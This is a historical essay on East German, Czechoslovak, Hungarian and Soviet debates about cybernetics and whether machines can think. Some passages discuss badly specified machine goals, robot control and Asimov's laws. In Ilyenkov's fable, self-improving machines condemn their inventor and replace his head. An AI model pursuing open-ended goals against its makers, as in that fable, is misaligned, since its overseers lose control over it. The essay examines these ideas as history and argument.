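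Klaus distinguished two stages in the development of these machines. In an early automaton, the designer fixes the model once and for all, and the machine can take in only what the model already provides for. He compared this to apriorism, the doctrine that the mind has its basic forms of knowledge before any experience. In a more advanced automaton, the machine's experience of success and failure changes the designer's model, and the machine can experiment on its own model of the world.

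Like the machine that Borshchev and his co-authors imagined, this one meets Andryushchenko's point about the architect and the bee. The definition also keeps a link with Lenin, because a model of the outside world is a kind of reflection of it. Franz thinks the definition would have allowed Klaus to give up Lenin's concept of the image altogether, but Klaus never did.

The definition leaves out where a system's desires come from. The system picks the action that brings the "desired" reaction, but learning, as Steinbuch describes it, improves only its model of the world. A machine with a poor model and a badly chosen aim does little harm because it fails so often. As its model improves, it achieves the same bad aim more often. Wiener's 1960 warning about badly chosen purposes therefore applies more strongly to Klaus's advanced automaton than to his simple one.

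Klaus was confident that machines could surpass people in speed and range. He hoped for machines that would "play" with symbols faster and on a larger scale than people ever could, since human nerve impulses travel slowly. He was more guarded about whether machines could be creative. He contrasted schematic thinking, which follows an algorithm step by step, with creative thinking, which proceeds by trial and error, sometimes invents new rules, and produces results that nobody wanted or expected.

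The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate people from machines. Klaus counted trial and error among the methods of cybernetics, and a machine can make random attempts and keep the ones that work. Whether it can also tell an interesting surprise from a dull one is a separate question, and the machines of the 1960s were bad at it. Klaus seems to have expected people and machines to work together, with the machine giving a person more combinations to play with. The psychologist Friedhart Klix compared human problem-solving with a program on the ZRA 1, a computer built by the Zeiss works in Jena that did 500 operations a second.

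Klaus borrowed from the logician Joseph Bocheński a distinction between signs whose meaning lies in their content and signs whose meaning lies in the procedure they call for. The word "rook" has content for anyone who has seen the piece, but in a program the code for a rook matters only for what the machine must do with it next. Klaus held that a computer can work only with procedural meaning, so it needs instructions rather than a theory. The delegates in Dneprov's stadium also had only procedural meaning to work with.

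Dneprov's professor thought that settled the question against machines. Klaus thought such signs were still full signs, and that even having a role in a game of signs is a kind of meaning. A pawn means something to a chess player, though it stands for nothing outside the game. This reply works for chess and abstract mathematics, but less well for a word like "hot", the example in "Suema".

### Ley and the other opponents

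The philosopher Hermann Ley opposed Klaus on every occasion, and Segal thinks personal enmity was much of the reason. In *Dämon Technik?* (Technology, a Demon?), also published in 1961, Ley wrote that Wiener had made a fetish of technical information. He argued that classes, property and the laws of society are materially real and develop through production and class struggle, not through information. In a passage Baker quotes, he accused Wiener of leaving science for "a false utopia and philosophy".

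Ley was right that telling people about an unjust distribution of property does not redistribute it. If ownership decides how people live, fear of the machine is also misplaced, and the demon in his title is really the capitalist. But Ley's argument assumes that information only describes social relations. An economic plan is also information, and East Germany used its plans to instruct factories and move steel and workers every day, so it had less reason than most states to think information powerless.

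In a 1964 book, Klaus accepted the criticism that cybernetics was shaped by capitalism, and concluded that socialists needed their own cybernetics as an "auxiliary science" of Marxism-Leninism. He argued that private ownership prevented the West from using cybernetics fully. This position protected him for some years, but it conceded that a science is legitimate when it serves the right class, and in East Germany the party decided what served the working class.

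Some opponents did not object to the philosophy of cybernetics. The physicist Robert Rompe and the biologist Rapoport spoke against cybernetics in the Academy of Sciences, and the historian Segal reports that many natural scientists disliked being drawn into philosophical disputes and feared for the boundaries of their subjects. The biologist Jacob Segal wrote in 1958 that cybernetics did not belong outside technology, and in 1962 he went through its claims nearly point by point. He also argued that Soviet mathematicians, including Kolmogorov, had developed information theory before cybernetics and independently of it. Kolmogorov had published a theory of prediction in 1941 that resembled Wiener's, but he took up information theory only in the mid-1950s, after the American engineer Claude Shannon had founded it. Jacob Segal's claim about who came first also had no bearing on whether the theory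 applied to living cells.

The most interesting critic was Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, a pupil of Ley's who later oversaw the installation of the last ZRA 1 at the Humboldt University. He reviewed Georg Klaus's 1961 book for the country's main philosophical journal, which did not publish the review. Like Georg Klaus, he attacked the party's dogmatic teachers of Marxism, but he also accused Klaus of introducing cybernetics dogmatically. According to Segal, Klaus's prestige as a survivor of the camps and a double winner of the National Prize kept such criticism out of the journals, although Jacob Segal's article shows that some was published.

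By then the debate was also a question of loyalty, because opposing cybernetics meant opposing Moscow. The Soviet party congress of October 1961 had endorsed cybernetics, and the East German leadership did the same a month later. Klaus devoted his article "For and Against Cybernetics" (1962) to the Soviet congress.

### Ulbricht and the self-regulating economy

In January 1963 Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, told a party congress that cybernetics deserved special support. His reasons were practical. The economy had been in crisis in 1960 and 1961, and in 1963 the party began a reform, the New Economic System, which tied industrial prices to costs and planned profits. In 1964 Ulbricht described the aim as a degree of self-regulation in the economy on the basis of the plan. Cybernetics, the science of self-regulation, suited that aim, and Klaus had already argued that it was compatible with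 Marxism.

In 1965 Klaus and Gerda Schnauss used cybernetics to work out how often the director of a group of factories should check on them. They applied a theorem from communications engineering, by which an observer loses no information if he samples a signal at intervals shorter than 1/(2B), where B is the signal's highest frequency. If the fastest swing in output that matters repeats every four weeks, B is a quarter of a cycle per week, and the director must check more often than once every two weeks. Checking less often would miss swings, while checking every hour would create pointless paperwork.

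The calculation is correct for signals such as thermometer readings, which do not depend on who is looking. But a factory manager can lose a bonus by reporting a bad month, and so has a reason to misreport. The theorem can be used to work out how often to collect the figures, not to check whether they are true.

In 1966 Klaus also applied the idea of self-regulation to government. Engineers distinguish steering, in which a command is sent without feedback, from regulation, in which the result corrects the next command. A heating system that comes on by the calendar is steered, while one with a thermostat regulates itself. Klaus wrote that perfect democracy would be regulation throughout and that total centralism would be perfect steering. He said he would set aside freedom and human dignity and ask only whether a totally steered system could work. He pictured a socialist state made of smaller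 systems that were free to decide for themselves within general guidelines, and he treated the party as a system that learns.

Ulbricht was still enthusiastic about cybernetics in April 1967, when he promised another congress that the party would study the subject until it had mastered it completely. Klaus and his pupil Heinz Liebscher had just written an introduction to cybernetics that eventually went through nine printings of 100,000 copies each. Teachers of Marxism who had resisted the subject for years now thought it prudent to show an interest. That summer the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that one group of young East German planners called the computer on which they modelled the economy "the functionary guillotine".

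Much of this was talk. The government sent hundreds of young people to the Soviet Union to train as cyberneticians, but they came home to find no use for what they had learned. Factory managers could not apply the theories. Franz explains that prices can regulate production only if they are free to move, and officials still set them for administrative and political reasons. Managers had to behave as if there were a market. Klaus blamed officials for applying his principles half-heartedly and for their habit of falling back on direct orders. He may have been right, but an economy has no working feedback to improve if the central authorities can cancel every signal they dislike.

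N. Joachim Lehmann, a mathematician in Dresden, designed the D4a, a small computer cheap enough to stand on one person's desk. He recalled that officials preferred large computing centres because those would allow central control of the whole society, whereas his machine would spread computing power in ways that nobody could easily supervise.

### Why the party turned against it

The first reprimand came before the fashion for cybernetics reached its height. In 1966 the Politburo asked Liebscher to study how the party might reorganise its flow of information. Kurt Hager, its chief ideologist, Erich Honecker and the economic planner Günter Mittag formally rebuked him for the result, though Segal notes that they objected only to its cybernetic idea of information. In the same year Liebscher published a pamphlet on management, which argued that capitalists direct, the socialist economy controls,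 and an ideal cybernetic society would regulate. Loyal readers could take this as a forecast of communism, but a suspicious reader could see that it required the party to give up control.

In 1968 the Czechoslovak reformers frightened the East German leadership, and the search for revisionists began. Dogmatic philosophers attacked Klaus's new book on game theory because it cited "enemies of the proletarian class" such as the mathematician John von Neumann. In April 1969 the Central Committee condemned an article by Liebscher, and Hager denounced him by name in *Neues Deutschland*. The editor who had printed the article immediately lost his post.

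Honecker replaced Ulbricht in 1971. According to Segal, Honecker declared at that year's party congress that cybernetics and systems research had finally proved to be pseudosciences. Segal cites no source for this, and it fits poorly with what Hager wrote in *Einheit* that November. Hager called cybernetics important and said it would remain so, but he wrote that the party could not allow it to replace Marxist philosophy, political economy or the socialist science of management, or allow a specialist's language to become the party's political language. If that happened, he wrote, the party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist.

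Hager had understood the issue well. Cybernetics threatened nobody as a technique for running a steelworks, and economists went on holding conferences on it until 1985. As a general theory, however, it applied to every system that steers, including the Central Committee, and gave anyone a standard for judging whether the committee was steering badly. The leaders feared the people who spoke for the computers, whom they could simply dismiss, but nobody in this quarrel feared that a computer would seize power.

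Klaus had been seriously ill since 1962 and dictated his last works from his bed. His preface to the third edition of *Cybernetics and Society* reads like self-criticism, but he went on publishing. His 1973 book on cybernetics as a new universal philosophy of society came out in the series "Critique of Bourgeois Ideology". He died in 1974.

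## The argument in Czechoslovakia and Hungary, 1955–1978

Readers in Prague and Budapest followed the Soviet argument about thinking machines largely in translation, and local authors then assessed it in their own journals. They wrote about what machines can do and did not take up the question of how well a ruling party governs, which had caused trouble for cybernetics in East Germany.

### Kolman between Moscow and Prague

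Arnošt Kolman, a Prague native who spent much of his life in Moscow, helped bring the subject to Czechoslovakia. He headed the philosophy institute of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences for a few years around 1960. By then Czech scientists knew his defence of cybernetics, which *Pokroky matematiky, fyziky a astronomie* (Advances in Mathematics, Physics and Astronomy) had printed in 1956. The previous issue contained the paper by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, so the translator left out Kolman's pages on entropy and referred readers to that paper.

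Attacks had also appeared abroad. Kolman named two articles that he thought were as one-sided as Materialist's, one in the French journal *La Pensée* in 1953 and one in a Polish philosophical journal in 1954.

He also showed his readers how an electric circuit can do logic. In this scheme, 0 stands for a contact that lets current through and 1 for a contact that blocks it. Two contacts in series block the current if either of them does, and two in parallel block it only if both do. Each contact also has an opposite, which blocks current when the first lets it through and lets it through when the first blocks it. These rules have the same form as the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If an engineer connects a contact and its opposite in parallel in front of a lamp, the lamp always lights, just as "it is raining or it is not raining" is always true.

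### Tondl on function and material

The same journal then published a survey of the quarrel over Kolmogorov's lecture, *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (On the Discussion about the Prospects of Cybernetics) (Tondl 1963), which did not cite Kolman. Czech readers could already read the lecture in translation, as an appendix to *Machine and Thought* (1962), a book by the Soviet writers Rovensky, Uyomov and Uyomova.

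Tondl thought that questions of the form "Can machines …?" cause confusion until someone specifies what they mean. "Machines" may mean those of the day or any that people might ever build. "Thinking" may mean the result alone or the whole process that produces it in a human being. He thought Turing's game did not clear this up, because "X is convinced that the machine thinks" does not imply that the machine thinks. Like Kolman, he was dissatisfied with Wiener's view that such questions are a matter of words, which Wiener had illustrated with Humpty Dumpty, who makes words mean whatever he likes.

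Among the practical objections, Tondl took reliability more seriously than size. If a machine had ten billion parts, roughly the number of nerve cells in the cortex, and each part ran for a billion hours on average before failing, the machine would still lose ten parts an hour. John von Neumann and others had therefore studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, if a part gives a wrong answer once in 100 times, three such parts deciding by majority vote will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. This requires three times as many parts, and Tondl mentioned the American J. T. Culbertson's idea of "uneconomical robots", which do what nature does but need more components. He added that brains also fail, so the difference is one of degree.

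Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky argued against Kolmogorov in *Tekhnika – molodezhi* in February 1962. They accepted that automata would do more and more, but held that the more a machine could do, the less it would resemble a living being. Tondl illustrated this with the steam hammer, which works far better than a stone hammer but looks much less like a clenched fist. Similarly, jets resemble birds less than the first aeroplanes did. A model tortoise that performed more of a tortoise's functions would need additional parts, which would give it properties that no tortoise has.

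Tondl found this persuasive, with two reservations. First, engineers need not always work with metal and electricity. They were already thinking about chemical and biochemical computers, so a machine's material might one day come closer to nature's. Second, the word "property" was ambiguous. When doctors say that an artificial kidney has the same properties as a natural one, they mean that it can take over the kidney's work during an operation with minimal risk, not that it has the same shape. He suggested more generally that whether two things count as the same may depend on whether people can exchange one for the other without increasing the risk in some practical decision.

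Tondl thought the two sides had not refuted each other, because Kolmogorov was talking about function, while Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky were talking about material and method. He agreed with Kolmogorov about function. He saw no reason to set a fixed limit on the functions machines could perform, and thought they would probably perform some that exist nowhere in nature or society. But he would not define every property by function alone, because function and material are both abstractions from the same thing, and which one matters depends on the purpose.

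The kidney test makes the dispute more manageable, though it does not give a single answer about thinking. A program that diagnoses illnesses as safely as a doctor would pass for that purpose. It might fail completely as a friend, because people want a friend to care about them, and even an exact imitation of caring would not do. Someone who asks whether the program "really" thinks has not yet said what they would use it to replace.

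Tondl's most original objection was to Kolmogorov's promise that science would one day define will, thought and emotion exactly. He pointed out that science had dropped some old terms instead of defining them. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and nobody now looks for its exact definition. Science might also drop "emotion" or "will", perhaps because each word covers quite different processes that only feel like one. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for the definition and then test machines against it. Tondl concluded that the greater difficulty was finding out what people do when they think, since engineers already knew what their computers did.

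*Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966), by Radovan Richta's team at the Academy, is the best-known book in the Czechoslovak discussion of technology. It is about how automation would change work and society, whereas Tondl's article deals much more directly with whether machines can think.

### What Hungarian readers had to go on

Hungarians could read the main texts in two collections. *The Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1963) consisted of Soviet essays from 1961 by Berg, Kolman, Anokhin and others. *The Classics of Cybernetics* (1965) included work by Turing, Wiener, von Neumann and Claude Shannon alongside Sobolev and Lyapunov. *Machine and Thought* came out in Hungarian in 1964. A reader in Budapest could compare the Soviet critics with the Western authors they criticised, which few Soviet readers could have done in 1953.

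Hungarians also built machines. In the late 1950s the logician László Kalmár designed one at Szeged that evaluated logical formulas with electric circuits, and the engineer Tihamér Nemes worked on machines for logic and chess. The two philosophical papers of the 1970s list neither man among their sources. Machines like Kalmár's would have done little to settle the argument, because even Kolman granted that a machine can carry out formal logic.

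### Gáspár's answers to the Soviet objections

In 1976 the Hungarian philosophical review *Magyar Filozófiai Szemle* published Gáspár's *A gépi gondolkodás lehetőségének tagadásával kapcsolatos szemléleti korlátokról* (On the Limits of Outlook behind the Denial of Machine Thought), a long attack on the essays of 1961. Gáspár admitted that the books he had read had led him to try to prove machine thought impossible, and that he had given up when he saw that their arguments did not hold. He criticized texts fifteen years old because he feared that philosophy teachers were still passing them on.

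Gáspár's favourite method was to repeat an opponent's sentence with "flying" in place of "thinking". Berg had written that when a person looks through a microscope, the person thinks, and nobody credits the instrument with thought. Another Soviet author had added that it makes no sense to ask whether the microscope or the person sees better, since a person sees better with a microscope. Gáspár replied that, by the same reasoning, an aeroplane does not fly, and a person merely flies better with one. He thought his opponents had looked only at the machine's relation to its user, in which it is always a tool, and had overlooked its relation to its surroundings, in which an aeroplane really does fly and a robot might really think.

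This refutes the claim that a tool can never do what people use it for. It does not settle whether thinking is more like flying or like seeing, which a microscope helps people do but does not do itself.

A second group of critics based their argument on the machine's program. The philosopher Ukraintsev had written that a machine's original program already contains, as abstract possibilities, every program the machine will later work out for itself. Gáspár compared this to claiming that a newborn baby already knows, as abstract possibilities, everything it will ever learn. He agreed that a program must exist before it runs, but saw no reason why a human had to write it, since it could arise in the machine while other programs were running. For him, the real question was whether engineers could give a machine the ability to learn without a teacher and then educate it.

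Critics also pointed to machines' internal workings. One argued that because a machine's "concept" is only a certain state of the machine, it is not a concept. Gáspár warned that the same method would soon prove that people do not think, because once brain researchers found the nerve processes behind human logic, a critic could say that these too were only physical states. This is his best argument, and it also answers Kolman's claim that automata only perform physical actions.

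Anokhin had a more specific objection from physiology. He held that in a true conditioned reflex, the brain first combines the signal with the whole situation, then prepares a mechanism for judging the result before it acts. He called the lack of such a mechanism in machines an obstacle in principle. Gáspár compared the mechanism to part of a computer's operating system, the program that manages all the others. He said that anyone who thought the mechanism impossible to model was denying that people could come to know it.

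Others repeated Materialist's charge of mechanism. Gáspár replied by asking whether shipbuilders had reduced fish to a lower form of matter. He argued that engineers who build something to perform a function do not claim to have explained the creature that performed it first. He gave a similar reply to the old argument that machines cannot think because thinking arose through labour, pointing out that aeroplanes fly even though flight first arose through biological evolution.

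The Soviet work *Machine and Thought* held that an artificial brain would work like a natural one only if its cells had all the same physical and chemical properties, which meant making them of protein. Gáspár replied that by that standard an aeroplane would need living wings. In his view, a builder has to reproduce the brain's organisation and its capacity to reorganise itself. He did not see Lenin's sentence that there is no thought without a brain as an objection, because Lenin was attacking philosophers who denied that people think with their brains, not writing about robots.

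The same Soviet book made its case for consciousness by comparing a mountaineer and a sleepwalker who both walk confidently along a high roof. They behave alike, but only the mountaineer knows what he is doing. Gáspár agreed that behaviour cannot tell them apart, and remarked that the sleepwalker might also be a mountaineer. He looked for the difference in how the brain is organised and in whether its stored knowledge is active. In his view, a robot would need those features of consciousness that thinking requires. The rest would be so unlike ours that nobody would have the right to call it consciousness, but the robot would still think. This assumes that the features thinking requires are a matter of organisation. Gáspár expected research to explain them "within a few years", but half a century later researchers still have no agreed explanation.

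He was least thorough about interests, emotions, will and life in society. He printed about a page of quotations on these and proposed a procedure for answering the questions they raise, which was to find out what part each trait plays in thinking, ask whether society needs it in a machine, and then judge whether a machine without the unneeded traits still thinks. This plan is reasonable, but it postpones the objections that the editors of the 1968 Soviet collection had considered the strongest.

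### Gáspár's robot and the danger it might pose

Although Gáspár defended the idea of thinking machines, he rejected Turing's test. He argued that two systems capable of infinitely many behaviours may agree in every case so far and differ in the next, so no number of good answers gives a reason to expect another unless one knows the system's inner laws. This goes too far, because a pupil who solves fifty unfamiliar problems has given good reason to expect success with the fifty-first, though nobody has examined the pupil's brain. Since he distrusted behaviour as evidence, Gáspár proposed copying the brain. Researchers would first describe its elements and organisation, then build computer modules organised in the same way, and finally send the robot through a kind of school. He acknowledged that artificial intelligence research was taking entirely different routes, and that he could not judge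 whether they would succeed.

He also discussed control, which the Soviet essays had mostly dismissed by calling the machine a tool. Robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must do no harm to people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Lem had criticised these three laws in a book on science fiction that appeared in Hungarian in 1974. Lem argued that a robot that worked out all the consequences of its acts would freeze, because it would never have full information and so could never be sure of harming nobody, and that a robot that learned might learn the wrong things.

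Gáspár replied that these difficulties either vanish or become familiar ethical problems if "robot" is replaced with "human being". People make quick decisions with incomplete information, and schools make sure they learn the basics. A robot could likewise go through a training and testing laboratory before starting work. The comparison leaves out how much pupils already share with their teachers when they start school, including fear, affection and a need for company, whereas under Gáspár's own plan engineers would give a robot only what its job required.

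His second safeguard was that society builds only what it needs. Nobody manufactures gold by nuclear reactions, he argued, although physicists know how. Society would likewise refuse to build a robot as free as a person, because that would be pointless and dangerous. If some generation of robots did become a threat, he wrote, society would presumably stop developing them, but he put a question mark in brackets after that sentence. His doubt was justified, because a robot can be both useful and dangerous, and society would then have a reason to keep developing it.

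### Benedikt on where modelling ends

Two years later Benedikt replied in the same journal with *A gondolkodási folyamatok gépi modellezésével kapcsolatos filozófiai problémákról* (On Philosophical Problems of the Machine Modelling of Thought Processes). She accepted nearly all of Gáspár's conclusions, though she noted that most of his arguments were not new. She objected that he had ignored the foreign literature of the past fifteen to twenty years and had directed his criticism at pioneers instead of the teachers who still relied on them. The recent literature she used was also largely Soviet. She took several of her replies from the Moscow philosopher L. B. Bazhenov, so by then Hungarians were using newer Soviet authors to correct older ones.

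Her main proposal was to separate the question of how far machines can model thought from the question of whether people may call what such machines do "thinking". She considered the first much more important, since its answer matters whatever word people use. Gáspár had refused to treat the word as a separate issue. He held that whether a machine thinks is a matter of objective fact, and he quoted Engels's remark that a shoe brush does not grow mammary glands when somebody classes it with the mammals.

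Benedikt's argument about modelling relied on a theorem by the Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Like Wiener, they treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough impulses arrive. A cell with two inputs acts as "and" if it needs both to fire, and as "or" if it needs only one. With cells that can block others, a network can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. So if someone describes exactly an ability that machines supposedly lack, that description can be used to design a network that has it.

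Benedikt answered the claim that machines cannot create with an example from Glushkov. People needed centuries to find the general solution of the quadratic equation, but a computer can find it by trying combinations of elementary operations and substituting each resulting formula into the equation to check it. The example is a strong reply to critics such as the French physiologist Cossa, the Kossa of the 1968 Soviet foreword. When there are too many combinations to try, as in chess, a program can use rules of thumb, such as dropping any line of play that puts the queen in immediate danger. The program then searches much faster but never finds a brilliant queen sacrifice.

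But she went too far in concluding that a machine can solve any task defined with logical rigour. The theorem covers behaviour that people can describe, and one can define a task exactly without being able to describe how to do it. For example, Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop. On such problems, Tondl had followed Turing and Kolmogorov in replying that people have limits too.

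Benedikt thought general abilities posed a harder problem. Researchers had machines that recognised triangles, but none that recognised likeness in general. Von Neumann had pointed out that a full description of everything people see as a triangle, including badly drawn and half-finished ones, would be extremely long, and that triangles are a tiny part of what people recognise. The shortest description of visual likeness might be a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. Benedikt concluded, much like Gáspár, that engineers would have to understand the brain's inner mechanisms, at least for abilities of this kind. The same applied to creative work, where machines could check and develop an idea but nobody could yet formalise the moment when it arrives.

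She knew of no law of nature that put any part of thinking beyond machines, and thought such a limit very unlikely. But she denied that a materialist must believe that human thought can be copied completely. As she read Kolmogorov and Sobolev, they held that doubting this meant doubting that the world is knowable. She answered that if thought has infinitely many rules, people might be able to learn any one of them but never all of them. She thought it probably does, because thinking depends on motives, which reflect people's needs in the world, and the world is inexhaustible.

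Tondl had met an earlier version of this argument in *Machine and Thought*, which credited the brain with infinitely many properties. He replied that every material thing is inexhaustible in that sense, but that a brain has only a finite number of possible responses to given situations. His point also counts against Benedikt's argument. A person has only a finite number of occasions to act in a lifetime, and children learn to understand other people's motives without a complete list of them. Benedikt herself allowed that infinitely many motives might arise from a finite number of rules.

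Like Kolmogorov, she wanted to revise the Marxist definition of thinking, but she would have said that machines think only if they matched human functions completely, or at least in the essentials. Until then, she wanted the definition to emphasise what machines could not yet do. Such a definition would have to change each time machines gained one of those abilities, so they might never meet it, however much they improved.

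Benedikt also saw a danger in the inexhaustibility of motives. She retold a story by W. W. Jacobs, which Wiener had also used, about a monkey's paw that grants wishes. The owner asks for 200 pounds, and a man from the firm where his son works brings him that sum as compensation for the son's death in an accident. The owner then wishes his son back, a ghost appears, and he uses the last wish to send it away. Benedikt wrote that the paw did precisely what he asked, just like a machine that takes account only of the motives people have consciously programmed, and that leaving out a single motive could be catastrophic.

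The warning holds if there is even one motive that nobody thought of, so there need not be infinitely many. It also casts doubt on Gáspár's trust that society would stop developing robots once they became dangerous, because people may not see the danger in time, just as the owner of the paw saw nothing wrong with his wish until the money arrived.

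## Ilyenkov against the cyberneticians, 1966–1979

Gáspár hoped to build a thinking robot by copying the organisation of the brain. The Moscow philosopher Evald Ilyenkov held that even a perfect copy would not think, because the brain itself does not think. In his view, people think with the help of their brains, just as they walk with the help of their legs.

Ilyenkov worked at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy from 1953 until his death (Osipov 2013, *The Existential Dialectics of Evald Ilyenkov*). He was at odds with the dogmatists who had condemned cybernetics. In 1954 he and Valentin Korovikov, both junior lecturers at Moscow University, wrote theses on philosophy and the sciences that infuriated the professors who had risen under Stalin. According to the International Friends of Ilyenkov, in *Ilyenkov Texts*, the two survived only because Khrushchev's 1956 speech pushed the affair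 into the background.

Ilyenkov himself sat on Aksel Berg's cybernetics council, as did Anatoly Arsenyev and the psychologist Vasily Davydov, with whom he wrote "Machine and Man, Cybernetics and Philosophy" in 1965 (Timashov 2023, *Gilbert Simondon and Evald Ilyenkov on Humanism and Technocracy*). The article appeared in 1966. The three men objected to the "hot heads" among the admirers of cybernetics, in the Soviet Union as well as in the West, but did not want to limit the development of computers. Ilyenkov developed the philosophical side of the case in his 1968 book *On Idols and Ideals*.

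### Who does the thinking

The main argument of the 1966 article is that a human brain comes to think only if its owner takes part from childhood in a system of human relations and learns its demands and norms. A model of a brain, however exact, has not done this, so the article concludes that anyone who builds one and expects it to think has misunderstood what thinking is.

A child learning to count is a simple example. The number words, their order and the rule against skipping one all existed before she was born. She learns them by counting spoons and stairs with adults, who correct her when she leaves out seven. Neither the word "seven" nor the rule was in her nerve cells at birth.

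Kolman had already argued that labour in society produced human thought, but he was mostly concerned with the origin of the species. Ilyenkov and his colleagues applied the idea to each person's upbringing. This strengthens the argument, because people learn things from their upbringing that no wiring diagram of a newborn's brain would show. It also leaves more room for thinking machines, because people might bring up a machine too.

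Rezaev and Tregubova (2024), in *Philosophy of Social Intercourse and Artificial Intelligence*, report Ilyenkov's view that anyone who wanted to model human thinking would have to create a whole society of machines or admit a machine to human society. In the second case, the builders would have to make the machine like a human being, or it would be a defective member of society, unable to use everything that civilisation had produced. The argument therefore rules out thought in an isolated machine, but it requires only that a machine living among people be like them.

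Much of human culture, from staircases to recipes, assumes a human body. But blind people and paralysed people take part in it, and the evidence Ilyenkov later valued most came from students who could neither see nor hear. This makes it hard to say which human features a machine would need to take part.

Language systems of 2026 are trained on texts that people wrote to one another, so they are not isolated brain models. They also learn norms, crudely, when developers adjust them according to human judgements of their answers. Ilyenkov could reply that such a system learns from recipes without ever feeding anybody. Rezaev and Tregubova point out that he located the social nature of human beings in joint labour more than in the use of language. But these systems also do some work alongside people, such as writing programs that somebody then runs. To exclude them from joint labour, he would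 have to say what distinguishes a fellow worker from a tool. Andryushchenko had offered one answer in 1960, that only the worker has needs.

### The ideal

Ilyenkov called what a child takes in from others "the ideal", and set out his theory of it in a 1962 encyclopaedia article of that title. The term covers meanings and norms that exist in shared human activity and culture, not inside a single brain.

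Ilyenkov modelled his concept of the ideal on Marx's account of money. In *Capital*, Marx called the price of a commodity an ideal form, distinct from the commodity's tangible body. According to *Reality of the Ideal*, a commentary on Ilyenkov's concept, the standard Russian translation described this form as existing only in people's minds. Ilyenkov objected that Marx was describing a real economic relation between goods, not a state of mind.

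A chemist who analyses a ten-rouble note finds paper and ink but no value, and a surgeon would not find the value in the owner's brain either. The value consists in what people do with such notes. A man who privately decides that the note is worthless can still buy bread with it, but if all the shopkeepers decide so, he can buy nothing with it, whatever he believes. Ilyenkov thought of the meanings of words and the rules of logic in a similar way, and he directed this concept of the ideal at both idealists and the crude materialism of official Soviet philosophy. His fullest account, Ilyenkov (2012), in *Dialectics of the Ideal*, dates from the mid-1970s, but no complete version appeared until thirty years after his death.

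Ilyenkov's theory gave him a consistent answer to Gáspár's later warning that critics who dismissed a machine's concepts as mere physical states would have to dismiss human ones too. He could agree, because on his theory looking for a thought in the brain is like looking for the value of a banknote in the paper.

But this removes the brain's advantage over the computer. If physical states are never thoughts by themselves, the fact that a machine has only physical states cannot count against it. Its part in people's shared activity is what matters. When a bank's computer moves ten roubles from one account to another, the debt is really gone, and nobody says the computer only simulated a payment. Ilyenkov would presumably have said that the bank had paid, using a machine. His theory allows that answer, but it does not show why a machine could never be more than an instrument in such dealings.

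### Contradiction

Ilyenkov also argued that a machine built on mathematical logic cannot think as people do. Reality contains contradictions, he held, and human thinking has to endure the "tension of contradiction" until it finds a real way of resolving them. But contradictions wreck the scheme by which such a machine works.

The premise about logic is correct for the usual formal systems. Suppose a system accepts both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". From the first, it can infer "the bridge is open or 2 + 2 = 5", since a statement with "or" is true if either half is. Because it also accepts that the bridge is not open, it can then infer that 2 + 2 = 5. It could prove anything else in the same way.

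Marx's theory of profit shows what Ilyenkov had in mind. Goods exchange at equal values, yet the owner of money regularly ends up with more than he started with. Cheating does not explain this, because one trader's gain is another's loss. Marx kept both claims and looked for a commodity whose use creates value, which he found in the capacity to work. If it takes four hours of labour to produce what a worker needs each day, and the worker works for eight, the employer can pay the full value of what he buys and still gain four hours. Chukhrov (2020), in *The philosophical disability of reason*, stresses that for Ilyenkov such discoveries come from going beyond the given data into real economic life, not from extracting a common feature from the data.

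Whether or not Marx's economics is right, the finished explanation contains no contradiction. Reaching it required holding two conflicting claims for a while without dropping either, and continuing to look. It is not obvious that a computer lacks this ability. A court archive can store contradictory testimony because storing it does not require drawing inferences from it. Similarly, a program can follow consistent rules while it stores and compares inconsistent statements. Even a formal logic can tolerate contradictions. In 1948 the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a system in which a contradiction does not allow one to prove everything.

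Language systems learn from texts that disagree about almost everything. They can usually explain a conflict between two sources and suggest how to settle it, though they sometimes just gloss over it. So Ilyenkov's argument applies instead to a machine that uses ordinary logic to deduce whatever follows from all the statements it has accepted. That was a reasonable target in the 1960s, when many people expected formal logic to lead to machine thought.

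Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul gave a good answer for the cyberneticians too, in a 1979 book. They argued that creative reasoning turns into routine over time, so denying that routine counts as thought cuts thought off from its own past. Long division, for example, was once a skill of scholars and is now a procedure for schoolchildren. Chukhrov counters with Ilyenkov's view that reasoning changes in kind when people formalise it and is then no longer thought. Ilyenkov may be right about long division. But on his view, whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as thinking at that moment, as it does under the definition Benedikt proposed in Hungary.

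### "The Mystery of the Black Box"

Ilyenkov first attacked the cyberneticians in a piece of science fiction, "The Mystery of the Black Box." He wrote it in 1962, according to Timashov, but the literary journal *Novy mir* (New World) refused it. Another periodical printed it, and he later included it in *On Idols and Ideals*.

A scholar named Adam Adamich decides that the brain is not essentially different from a computer. Since human minds develop so slowly, he builds machines that learn and improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, eventually hears everything on the planet. There are no sounds in space, so it has nothing left to achieve, but its program still requires it to improve. For such cases, the machines set up a Black Box, which swallows every contradiction and all surplus data. In the end they find Adam Adamich guilty of thinking too much, cut off his head and replace it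 with a memory device.

The story is a weak argument about machines, because an engineer could design the ear to stop once it has heard everything. But the ear's problem, like Suema's, comes from an open-ended purpose that its maker had not thought through. Ilyenkov also imagined machines that improve one another until their inventor becomes an obstacle. He seems to have meant this to ridicule people who admired machines, not as a forecast.

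### The idol and the people behind it

Ilyenkov was most interested in why anyone would want, or fear, a machine cleverer than a human being. He thought the choice between man and machine concealed a relation between people. In his view, the division of labour under capitalism gives workers such narrow tasks that they already function as parts of a larger machine, so an actual machine can easily replace them. People then see their own subjection in distorted form, as a story about clever machines that will enslave them. He concluded that the urgent task was to make living people wiser and stronger than the industrial machinery that had escaped their control.

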